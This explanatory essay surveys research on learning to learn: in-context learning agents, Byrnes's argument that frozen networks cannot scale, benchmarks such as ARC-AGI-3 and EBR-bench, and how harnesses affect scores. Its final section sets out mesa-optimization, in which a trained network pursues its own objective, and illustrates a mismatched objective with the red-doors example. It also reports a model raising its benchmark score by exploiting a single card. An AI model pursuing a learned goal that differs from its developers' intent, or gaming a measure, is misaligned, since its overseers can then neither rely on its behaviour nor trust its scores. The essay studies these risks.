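Marks's objection has less force against AdA, an agent that DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team presented in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). AdA learned from reward rather than by imitating learning histories, and its tasks varied far more. It moves in first person through simulated 3D worlds, each with its own rules about objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might be replaced by a purple cube when they come close together. The agent often has to discover the rules by experiment. After each trial of 10 to 40 seconds, the world resets but the agent keeps its memory.

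The single-player version trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks. Most random tasks are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn from, so a program kept selecting tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. The agent adapted much less well when tasks were selected at random.

The team then froze the weights and tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. It improved with more trials on over 80% of them, and it kept improving up to 13 trials, although training never allowed more than six. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA's scores rose about as quickly as those of practised human players. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. They solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using an object as a tool, which was extremely rare in AdA's training.

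The team measured these scores against what AdA achieved after further training on the test tasks, so they provide a direct comparison between learning in activations and learning in weights. In one hand-designed task, where combining the wrong objects leads to a dead end, the frozen agent did almost as well after eight trials as the retrained one.

So a frozen network can nearly match training the weights on a task that takes a few minutes to work out. But AdA's 13 trials last less than nine minutes, or at most 3,900 steps, and its training was about 25 million times longer. AdA also loses its memory when it moves to a new task. Longer memories and larger networks helped most when the agent had many trials, which fits the earlier finding that state size matters.

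### Environments unlike those in training

AdA's test worlds came from the same generator as its training worlds or followed the same kinds of rules. *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* (Kirsch et al., 2023) aimed for a bigger change between training and test environments. The training data were histories from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which the researchers multiplied by random matrices to create many artificial tasks, much as Kirsch had earlier done with images of digits. They report that the agents, with their weights frozen, then learned quite different robot-control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart or making a simulated two-legged animal run.

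Kirsch's slides on the project describe the results as early. They also show that the training histories skipped some of PPO's updates so that the transformer would learn to improve in larger steps. Byrnes objected, in the discussion of his essay, that the PPO agents used for comparison were very weak and that the graphs did not show a student outdoing its teacher. A defender of the work agreed about one graph and became less sure about another.

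*OmniRL* (2025) used randomly generated worlds instead of altered histories. Its agent learned several environments absent from training, including simple navigation problems and a swinging pendulum. The number of training worlds again affected the kind of learner that emerged. Agents that mainly identified known tasks needed fewer samples on familiar problems but often failed to generalise. The same defender said that OmniRL did not outperform decent PPO agents trained on each task. OmniRL is therefore better evidence that inner learning can be general than that it can replace training.

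### Keeping the first task while learning the second

A system that learns for a long time has to keep old skills as it acquires new ones. A network trained on one task and then another often loses the first skill, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2023) found that this also happens when the learning takes place in the network's state.

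The state of their network is itself a matrix of numbers. As the network reads each item, it uses the matrix to compute changes to the matrix. Outer learning sets only the starting values, so these are the weights in the sense used here, and everything that follows is inner learning. The network read 75 labelled images from task A and then 75 from task B, each with five classes, and then labelled new images. The full training loss was

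− log p(y_A | x_A; W_A) − log p(y_B | x_B; W_AB) − log p(y_A | x_A; W_AB)

where W_A is the matrix after task A, W_AB is the matrix after both tasks, and x and y are a new image and its label. The last term rewards the network for remembering A after it has learned B. When the researchers left this term out, accuracy on A fell to about 20% after task B, which is no better than guessing. The network also forgot more as it got better at learning new tasks. Erasing the old task is apparently easier to learn than working around it, and nothing in the shorter loss discouraged it. With the last term included, the network kept task A.

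On a standard test, the network sees the ten handwritten digits two at a time and must then tell all ten apart. None of the methods compared could store old examples and revisit them. After extra training on sequences of five tasks, the network scored 84.3%, compared with 79.0% for the best earlier meta-learned method. Ordinary gradient descent scored 19.5%, about what a network would score if it remembered only the last two digits.

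The advantage did not extend to harder images. On reduced versions of two other benchmarks, the network scored 68% and about 62%, even with a pretrained image model. Leading methods score 81 to 88% on the full versions. Irie and colleagues conclude that training needs more varied data, but tasks with many more classes would also require very long training sequences. They suggest that ordinary text might contain something like their last term. For example, when a long document returns to an earlier subject, a model that has forgotten that subject incurs a higher loss.

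### Why Byrnes thinks it cannot scale

In his 2026 LessWrong essay, Byrnes argued that none of this can become what he calls real continual learning. His examples are how AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, changes over a million games against itself and how a 15-year-old becomes a world expert by 35. Besides keeping track of information, these learners form new concepts, build on them, and discover things that nobody has shown them.

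His argument is easiest to follow through an imagined experiment:

1. A network learns the video game Breakout over a million steps. Each step changes its weights, and later changes build on earlier ones.
2. A transformer watches this process and learns to predict the player's next move. Its developers then freeze it and let it play.
3. To go on improving as the player would, the frozen transformer has to work out in its activations what all the further weight changes would have done.
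4. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power, such as Solomonoff's predictor, could find the player's learning algorithm and run it. Training a transformer finds only the closest match among the calculations its layers can perform. Byrnes thinks no practical transformer can reproduce millions of steps of another large network's learning.

He concludes that the only practical way to find out where those steps lead is to run them, actually changing the weights. He extends this conclusion from imitation to any form of meta-learning, including training by reward. But he accepts that inner learning can reproduce a few steps of weight training, as von Oswald and colleagues showed. He says future language models might match what a group of human geniuses could do in a minute, but not what the group could do in a hundred years.

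Part of the argument concerns the number of layers. At each position in a text, a layer can use only results from lower layers. A longer prompt therefore lets the network do more calculations side by side, but it doesn't lengthen the chain of calculations that depend on one another. A commenter on the essay inferred that a transformer's number of layers limits how many gradient steps it can take. That is too strict for simple problems, since some single layers in Fu and colleagues' regression network made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. But line fitting has shortcuts because the equations can be solved directly. A shortcut is much harder to see for a complicated game, where what a player discovers depends on what it has already tried.

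Byrnes proposes a thought experiment about language models. Developers train a model only on text from before linear algebra existed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model could not develop the subject further or answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices and how to multiply them, and the model has a limited number of layers in which to build up these ideas. A human student would also find the first pages baffling, but her brain would change over the following weeks until she could read them easily. The model's weights don't change as it reads, so Byrnes says it looks at the books with "fresh eyes" for every word it writes.

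The model keeps the keys and values it computed while reading, so that phrase is slightly misleading. If layer 30 computes something about matrices, later positions can use the result, but only from layer 31 upwards, which leaves fewer layers to use it in.

### Can written notes make up the difference?

Byrnes's main opponent in the discussion answered that a language model can write down its conclusions. The words then re-enter the network at the bottom layer, and the next stage of reasoning can start from them. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can run through as many as a million layers in sequence. But a token chosen from 100,000 options passes at most about 17 bits to the next step, whereas the activations at a single position contain thousands of numbers.

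The opponent also argued that stored keys and values can act like updated weights. If a model writes a good explanation of what a matrix is, the activations at the end of the explanation could hold a usable representation of the concept, even in the early layers, and the model could draw on it whenever matrices came up again. The opponent conceded that current models are bad at this and that ordinary pretraining may not teach it. Rewarding models for success on long tasks might teach it, because writing explanations they can use later would help them succeed. They could also learn to notice when an explanation had not helped and to try another.

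Byrnes replied that such notes are just more textbook material. If no text can explain eigenvectors to a newcomer in one pass through the layers, the model cannot write one for itself. A student's notes help her because learning the subject has already changed her, and they wouldn't be much use to her earlier self. The opponent found it plausible that a good enough text could exist for some near-future model, especially if training had taught the model to write for its own early layers. The opponent also thought that automating AI research might not require learning anything as deep as linear algebra, since models already know the relevant fields.

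Another commenter pointed out that ten years ago, the same reasoning might have seemed to rule out a frozen transformer doing eight hours of an expert programmer's work. Byrnes said these tasks require little or no learning from a system that has seen billions of lines of code. In his view, a person who had read code day and night for a century could do them by recombining familiar ideas. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes his position harder to test, because whenever a model succeeds, one can say that the task needed no new concepts.

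The disagreement depends partly on how many new ideas a model needs at once. With a rulebook, it can look up one rule, apply it, write down the result and continue. Byrnes accepts that a model could in principle carry out any calculation this way, but he doesn't count it as understanding and doesn't expect it to work in practice for a subject with many connected ideas.

A different architecture could remove some of the limits. For example, a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its state could use them as the weights of a second network and update them at every step. Byrnes agrees that this is possible in principle, but he strongly believes that training would not find such a procedure and that the procedure would be orders of magnitude slower than running the second network directly. He gives no experimental evidence for this.

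### A model from 1930 learns Python

Nobody has trained a modern language model on text that leaves out linear algebra, but Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a related experiment in *Introducing talkie*. They trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Because that text predates programming languages, though not linear algebra, they put examples of Python functions in the prompt and asked the model for new ones.

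They tested models of this kind at several scales and compared each with a "modern twin" that had the same architecture but was trained on web text, which includes code. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem and passed if at least one program was correct. This standard is generous, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would pass 63% of the time. Even so, the old-text models did much worse than their twins and improved slowly but steadily with scale.

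Every correct answer was either a simple one-line program or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model had to write the decoding function, and did so by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. It is also the kind of recombination Byrnes would expect, because subtraction was already familiar in 1930.

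The results fit his prediction better than his opponent's hopes, but they test it only partly. The prompts contained example programs rather than a textbook, and the experiment did not test whether a model trained by reward on long tasks could teach itself through extended notes. The twins had seen code in training, so the gap between the models mainly shows how much it helps to have Python in the weights, not the most that a frozen model could learn.

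Problems with the training text could make the scores too high or too low. Some later material got through the filters, and talkie learned from it about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war. If anything about computers also got through, the scores are too high. Scanning errors could lower the scores, because they make old text harder to learn from. In a separate test, models trained on conventionally scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

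### Proofs and new concepts

Byrnes also cited the experience of mathematicians, who he wrote seemed to agree that language models had impressive achievements but had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. Those achievements have since become much more impressive. In October 2026, an internal Claude model found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that solves the logic problem 3-SAT in less than exponential time, as Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Many results in computer science had assumed that no such algorithm exists. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November.

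These results show that AI systems can do more than repeat what people have already worked out. They do not directly answer Byrnes's point, because a proof can settle a famous problem by combining known concepts in a new way. Terence Tao and other Fields medallists made a related distinction in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), accepting that AI can solve major problems but saying that the real goal is understanding. Their statement came before the two results above, so it is not evidence of what mathematicians will learn from them.

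The proofs also don't show that learning in activations can replace learning in weights. The models that produced them had already learned a great deal of mathematics in training, while Byrnes's claim is about concepts missing from the weights. It would be stronger evidence against him if a frozen model introduced a new concept, kept building on it over a long project, and produced results that depended on several layers of such concepts. Andrew Lampinen suggests in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that new insights may not require this ability. A language model might discover something new in a field even if a mathematician could learn that field more efficiently.

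### Moving context into weights

Byrnes's argument does not apply to a system that keeps changing its weights. He agrees that a model that regularly trains on its own output would be running a real continual learning algorithm, but he doubts that language models could use one to develop new concepts without outside help. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports more optimism at Anthropic, where chief executive Dario Amodei thinks continual learning may be easier than it seems and Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution in 2026.

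One method is context distillation. A model first answers questions with some useful text c in its prompt. A copy of the model then trains to give the same answers without the text. One way to write the objective is

minimise over θ: Σₓ KL( p_θ₀(· | c, x) ‖ p_θ(· | x) )

where x is a question, θ₀ are the original weights, and KL measures how far the copy's predictions are from the original's. If c contains examples of the rule 2x + 1, the copy learns to answer 21 when it sees "10 gives ?" with no examples. It will then give that answer even when a user has some other rule in mind, unless the training questions also indicate when the rule applies. Unlike the question-by-question weight adjustments described earlier, distillation has to find one change that works for every question.

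A faster approach is to train a second network to produce the weight changes. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, from February 2026, does this for documents without a long training run for each one. A commenter cited it in reply to Byrnes, who answered that it did not meet his definition of real continual learning.

Successive updates can also interfere with one another. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes a model that reads a stream of texts and writes each one into its weights, without being able to return to earlier texts. The model is trained with reinforcement learning to choose where to make the changes, and the reward depends on both how much it learns and how much it forgets. Like MAML, the method looks for starting weights that work well after later updates, but the model also helps to choose those updates.

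Storing a fact in the weights doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught Qwen3 models twenty facts, one after another, and tested them on questions they had not seen. With every training method, the models were better at using a fact after training on varied examples of it than after training on the same wording repeatedly. This fits Byrnes's distinction between information and knowledge, though twenty separate facts are far simpler than a new field of science.

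Lampinen thinks a combination of existing methods may be enough. A model could write notes, retrieve them when needed and later distil the useful parts into its weights. It could also compress its stored keys and values, and researchers have sometimes managed to combine the compressed keys and values from several collections of documents. But the context can hold only a limited number of notes, and developers can't retrain a model on every conversation. Frequent updates are expensive, especially if each user needs different weights.

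He also considers whether something more basic has to change. Current models have one system that learns within a context and another that learns over all of training, with a sharp boundary between them. In brains, connections between neurons change over periods ranging from milliseconds to a lifetime, so short-term learning doesn't have to be transferred into long-term memory at any single point.

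## What is learning to learn as a capability, and how is it measured?

Suppose a model scores 12 points in its tenth attempt at an unfamiliar card game. If it also scored 12 in its first attempt, it already had the skill from training. If it normally scores 6 but scores 12 when its prompt contains records of good play, it can use examples that somebody else prepared. If it started at 6 and reached 12 through its own play, it learned from experience, which required choosing what to try and working out what went wrong. If it then takes three attempts instead of ten to make similar progress in another unfamiliar game, it has become faster at learning.

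A high score on a benchmark can reflect prior skill, use of examples, improvement over repeated attempts, or faster learning. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a measure that separates learning from prior skill. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how well it performs a particular task. A player who masters a game in ten rounds is more efficient than one who needs ten thousand, unless the quicker player had already practised something similar.

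That exception matters for language models, since nobody can list the tasks in their training data. Test designers can invent new tasks, or run the same model with and without its experience and compare the results.

### Getting faster within one prompt

In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 five short learning problems in a single prompt. Each problem was a "machine" that turned an input between 0 and 100 into an output, following a straight line with a little noise. The slopes varied around −2 and the intercepts were all close to −100, values the researchers chose because GPT-3 tended to expect rising lines. GPT-3's errors shrank as it saw more examples from one machine, and also from one machine to the next.

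Examples from earlier machines can help a learner predict a new one, even though each machine has its own line. A learner that has learned the shared intercept of about −100 needs only one example to estimate the slope. If an input of 50 gives −210, the slope must be about −2.2, so an input of 80 should give about −276. GPT-3's predictions shifted towards the machines' real slopes and intercepts. After two machines it predicted falling lines, and after three its estimates of the intercept had moved towards −100.

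GPT-3 also got better at playing slot machines over a series of imaginary casinos, with ten pulls in each. Its estimate of a machine's average reward fell from 545 points before the first casino to 6.5 by the end, much closer to the true average of zero. It became more consistent in choosing the machine that seemed better, too.

On 42 real datasets, however, most of the improvement appeared before GPT-3 saw any examples of the new task, because it had learned from earlier tasks what range the answers fell in. Much of the apparent gain in learning speed was therefore a better first guess, and the benefit was larger when the new task resembled the earlier ones. GPT-4 showed the same effect, though its predictions were slightly worse than GPT-3's. Neither model used notes or outside memory, but each problem had only five or ten observations.

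### Subtracting what the model could already do

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure improvement over much longer stretches of work. (It is unrelated to Tencent's similarly named CL-bench.) Each task is a series of problems that share some hidden structure. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction it leaves unused. The database has odd conventions, such as listing electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars. An agent that remembers them can skip some queries later. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns get new formats, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

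The researchers run every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on each problem. They then calculate

gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

where r_with and r_without are the average rewards with and without experience, and r_max is the highest average reward possible. The denominator is the room for improvement.

Suppose r_max is 1 and an agent uses 12 of its 15 queries when it starts fresh and 6 when it can draw on experience. Its reward rises from 0.2 to 0.6, so its gain is 0.4/0.8, or 50%. A more capable agent might need 6 queries when it starts fresh and an average of 4.5 with experience. Its reward rises from 0.6 to 0.7, so its gain is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. The second agent learned less from experience, although its final reward is higher.

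The other five tasks involve working in an unfamiliar codebase, forecasting disease outbreaks, predicting sales, playing poker and monitoring radio signals. In the radio task, the agent reads 90 scans and reports which parts of a frequency band are in use. Transmitters can fall silent for long periods, so an agent that considers only the latest scan will miss some of them.

The researchers compared several kinds of memory. The simplest keeps the whole conversation in the model's input. With a notepad, the model updates its own notes at each turn. The Mem0 program extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after each problem. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, use compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter summary.

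| Model | Memory | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole conversation | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole conversation | 20.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | $27 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% | $13 |
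| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Whole conversation | 6.2% | $15 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. Their results broadly support this, though Mem0 tied with plain context on GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad. The margins of error are between 3 and 9 percentage points, so small differences mean little. But GPT-5.4's gain ranged from 7.8% to 20.2% across memory setups with the same weights, so the choice of memory can more than double how much a network appears to learn.

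Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. To study this, the researchers separately measured what an agent carried over to the first problem after a change and what it learned afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most but was slower to learn new information. Adaptation was faster with plain context, though GPT-5.4 carried over almost nothing this way.

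Gain can also be misleading. In the database task, agents without experience often scored zero, and some of the gain came merely from avoiding those failures. In the disease task, hardly any system learned anything, although experts had judged the hidden structure learnable. The benchmark also did not test any method that updates weights, and stronger models have come out since.

### Practising a board game

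Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game about exploring a wilderness, to test learning from experience. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it consists mostly of cards, so poor vision matters little. The benchmark, EBR-bench, covers the first five days of the game's story, which take an experienced person two to four hours to play. A player can achieve up to 21 objectives.

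In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026), Epoch AI reported that models learned almost nothing from playing a game 10 or 30 times. Their scores stayed flat even though they had the rulebook, could take notes, and were told that only the last fifth of their games would count. Newer models beat those from a year earlier only because they started with higher scores.

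The models were weakest at managing fatigue, a mechanic that removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and a random player 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, and neither got better at avoiding it. They also tried few decks, although the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest and practice games had no penalty. When Epoch AI gave them an expert's advice, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. They apparently had trouble both discovering good strategies and using the ones they were given, though a later, more detailed guide helped more.

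Epoch AI now calculates a learning score, described on its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page. The score is a model's better result from the last two games in a run of ten, minus its better result from two games in a separate run with no practice. In July, these scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero, but in October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained between two and three. Since GPT-6 Astra came out in September, leading models have averaged above the median human score and have occasionally matched the best players.

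Some of the change in raw scores could come from changes to the test. Epoch AI switched from scoring the average of the final games to scoring the better of the last two, and in August it told models more clearly that they had to discover the objectives themselves. The learning score is less sensitive to these changes because it compares long and short runs of the same model.

Epoch AI recruited 15 people for the human comparison through the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks, and paid them $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. Two dropped out, and the rest used much the same text interface as the models. The best player achieved all 21 objectives. A person can't forget the game and start again, so the human learning score compares each player's last two games with their first two. This could exaggerate human learning because the players knew the early games didn't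 count, but Epoch AI reviewed the records and saw nobody treating those games as unimportant.

GPT-6 Astra's scores first jumped because it learned to exploit one card that lets a player avoid much of the fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card in September so that the benchmark would measure learning of the whole game instead of "one weird trick". A model needs to find such a trick only once, and after that it is hard to tell from its score whether it is improving at anything else, though finding the trick is arguably a good example of learning from experience. Epoch AI found that the ban made no significant difference to the scores of several other leading models. Astra's published score is from a run without the card.

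An outside auditor, Generality Labs, praised the game tasks in July but criticised them as a test of continual learning. Models forget the details of earlier games whenever compaction shortens the conversation, so they can only use what they learned if it is in the summaries or their own notes. The auditor found that these notes contained contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes. It suggested making models reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before each compaction. Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether models manage their memory without such help. It did adopt a version of another suggestion, to test models with less opportunity to take notes, which led to the learning score.

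The surrounding software has a large effect on the results. The network writes and uses its own notes, but the software determines when the rest of its memory is erased, a step called compaction. When Epoch AI made compaction happen earlier, GPT-5.5's score rose by 13.3 percentage points and Claude Fable 5's fell by 11.9. On a 21-point scale, those changes equal 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, about as large as most of the October learning scores.

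### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet helped to design, tests how quickly an agent learns a game without being told the rules. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two completed it on their first encounter.

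The scoring rewards skill-acquisition efficiency. An agent's score on a completed level is the ratio of the human's number of actions to its own, squared, with a small bonus allowed for beating the human. If a person needs 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Trying everything at random therefore earns very little. But the formula counts only actions in the game, so it doesn't penalize training or limit how much an agent computes between moves.

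When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found similar results later that spring, at 0.43% and 0.18%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and then Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra followed in September with two very different scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its results at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

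| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each column uses a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and sends back its moves. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and compacts the history when it gets too long.

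OpenAI had described the effect in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much output.

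### The network or the harness?

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness. It also objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

The headline goes too far, though. The adapter contains no advice about the games and only gives the network better access to what it has already seen and worked out. The network also matters a great deal, since the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% with the harness held fixed. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored only 38.3% even on the public games, which are easier than the ones Astra nearly completed, so a good memory evidently helps most when the network is good at using it.

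A harness can also contain human knowledge of the games. Before launch, the ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses after seeing three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on a different game it scored 0% with or without it. In the first case, the people who wrote the harness deserve much of the credit. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings like OpenAI's if the settings and cost are clear. ARC Prize now publishes results from both the standard harness and the adapter.

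Astra's notes give some idea of how it learned. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. One plan was to extend one mechanism, retract another and shorten the first again. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. Once leading models understood a game, they usually played it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

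Prior skill may still account for part of these scores. A developer could generate huge numbers of similar games and train a model on them, which would leave less to learn during the test. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. In one run, Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for the puzzles although nobody had given it to the model. The foundation designed the private games in ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but doesn't rule it out.

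Several newer models have nearly perfect scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, all from November, but doesn't name the harness for each score. Smaller or cheaper models from the same autumn score far lower, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8%. The benchmark can therefore no longer distinguish the leading models. It also covers only short, predictable games, most of which people can finish in minutes, so it doesn't test the years of cumulative learning that Byrnes's argument is about.

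### Video models

Learning from examples in the input now extends to models that generate video. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, tested Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and another video model, Seedance 2.5, without changing their weights or adding any components. One task scrambles the red, green and blue values of every pixel:

new red = 255 − blue, new green = green, new blue = (red + 128) mod 256

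Omni had to edit a picture using a rule that turns a pixel with values (200, 50, 30) into (225, 50, 72). The prompt described the rule in words, but without an example, Omni's results were no better than leaving the picture unchanged. One example reduced the error in 31 of the 32 prompt layouts that the researchers tried with still images, and four examples reduced it further in 28 of them.

An example that showed only a finished picture, without the original, helped almost as much as a complete pair. A model cannot learn a transformation from its output alone, and the rule was already in the text, so much of the benefit must come from showing the model what kind of result to aim for. The gradual improvement with more examples looks more like learning, but Hochlehnert and colleagues note that this trend alone cannot distinguish learning a task from recognising one.

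Both models also improved on most of the other tasks, which ranged from marking people's joints to solving mazes. Extra examples sometimes made results worse, especially in reasoning tasks, because the models mixed up elements from different examples. Each example also got fewer pixels when several shared one frame. Specialised models still do better on these tasks. The researchers chose the layout of the examples, but otherwise the gains came from the network itself, since it had no notes or compaction.

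### Robots that copy a demonstration

For a robot, the example can be a video of a person doing the job. Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, from August 2026, describes a model trained on tasks specified only by such demonstrations. Given one video and no further training, S1 carried out unfamiliar tasks lasting up to ten minutes, including potting a plant and cooking a pancake. The robot started the plant task 11 minutes after the video recording began. When the watering can from the video was missing, it used a cup of water instead.

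The company also trained a version that takes written instructions, using the same data and nearly the same design. With 100,000 hours of training data, the video version succeeded on 66% of the steps in unfamiliar tasks, compared with 9% for the written version. Since the two versions differed mainly in the form of the prompt, this is good evidence that the network uses the demonstration. To match the video version, the written version needed further training on about 380 demonstrations of the new task. With 2,000 it reached 86%, so updating the weights worked better than learning from the prompt when there was enough data.

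Skild AI ran these tests itself, and the 66% is an average over individual steps. People stepped in after failures so that the robot could attempt every step. If each step had an independent 66% chance of success, a robot working alone would complete ten steps in a row less than 2% of the time.

A demonstration may help a model much less if the model has not had this kind of training. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites a study in which a language model controlled a robot directly and a single demonstration produced no overall improvement. A robot may make hundreds of decisions during one task, and only a small part of the demonstration is relevant to each. The paper therefore treats choosing which part to show, and when, as a separate problem. If software makes this choice, any success would be partly due to that software, much as success on the language-model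 benchmarks is partly due to the memory systems.

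## Could a learned algorithm pursue goals of its own?

For every learned algorithm described so far, people chose the score to train on, such as prediction error or points in a game. The trained network itself may not aim at that score, or at anything. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked when training would produce a network with its own objective, and what that objective would be.

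As in the 2020 debate, an optimizer here is a system that searches internally for options that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If it produces a network that also searches, the network is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below"). The base objective is the score training uses to select weights, and the mesa-objective is the score the network uses to select among its own options.

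### Why training might favour search

The main argument is about variety. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of options still in play. Suppose training has P bits to spend on N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Suppose also that it costs f(x) bits to build a network that can do x bits of searching for itself in whatever situation it meets. Training divides its remaining effort among all the situations, so each one gets a total of

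(P − f(x))/N + x

If P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², the best network for 10 situations does only 5 bits of search, which raises the total for each situation from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5. For 100 situations, it does 50 bits, which raises the total from 100 to 125. For 200, the best choice is to devote all the training effort to search, which doubles the total from 50 to 100.

A second argument is that a search program can be shorter than the solution it finds. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a program that can solve any maze, so training that favors simple solutions might produce the program even if it used only one maze. Memory also helps, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a long calculation. A network that predicts people's behavior may also need some model of how they pursue goals, which it could then reuse.

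The same paper gives reasons why search might not appear. Simple rules are enough for noughts and crosses. Search takes time, so a limit on computation favours rules prepared in advance. Gradient descent also needs a path of gradual improvements, and a partly formed search algorithm may be useless.

The formula is a toy model, as its inventors acknowledge. Its weakest assumption is that the situations share nothing except that the same search procedure works in all of them. Real tasks usually share more than that. In the line-fitting experiments, a greater variety of tasks pushed networks from memorising towards a general method, but that method was ridge regression, which needs no search. DeepMind's AlphaStar and OpenAI Five played the complicated video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 very well without a built-in search procedure. They might have learned to search internally, but their results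 can be explained without it.

### Red doors

Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red. An agent that heads for red things earns the same rewards as one that heads for doors, so the rewards don't favor either. If a later maze has blue doors and red furniture, the agent that heads for red things will navigate skilfully to the furniture.

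Hubinger and colleagues use "inner alignment" for the task of making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and "outer alignment" for making the base objective match what the developers want. If the agent goes to red furniture, inner alignment has failed. If the developers wanted the agent to leave the building, and some doors lead to cupboards, then rewarding it for reaching doors is a failure of outer alignment.

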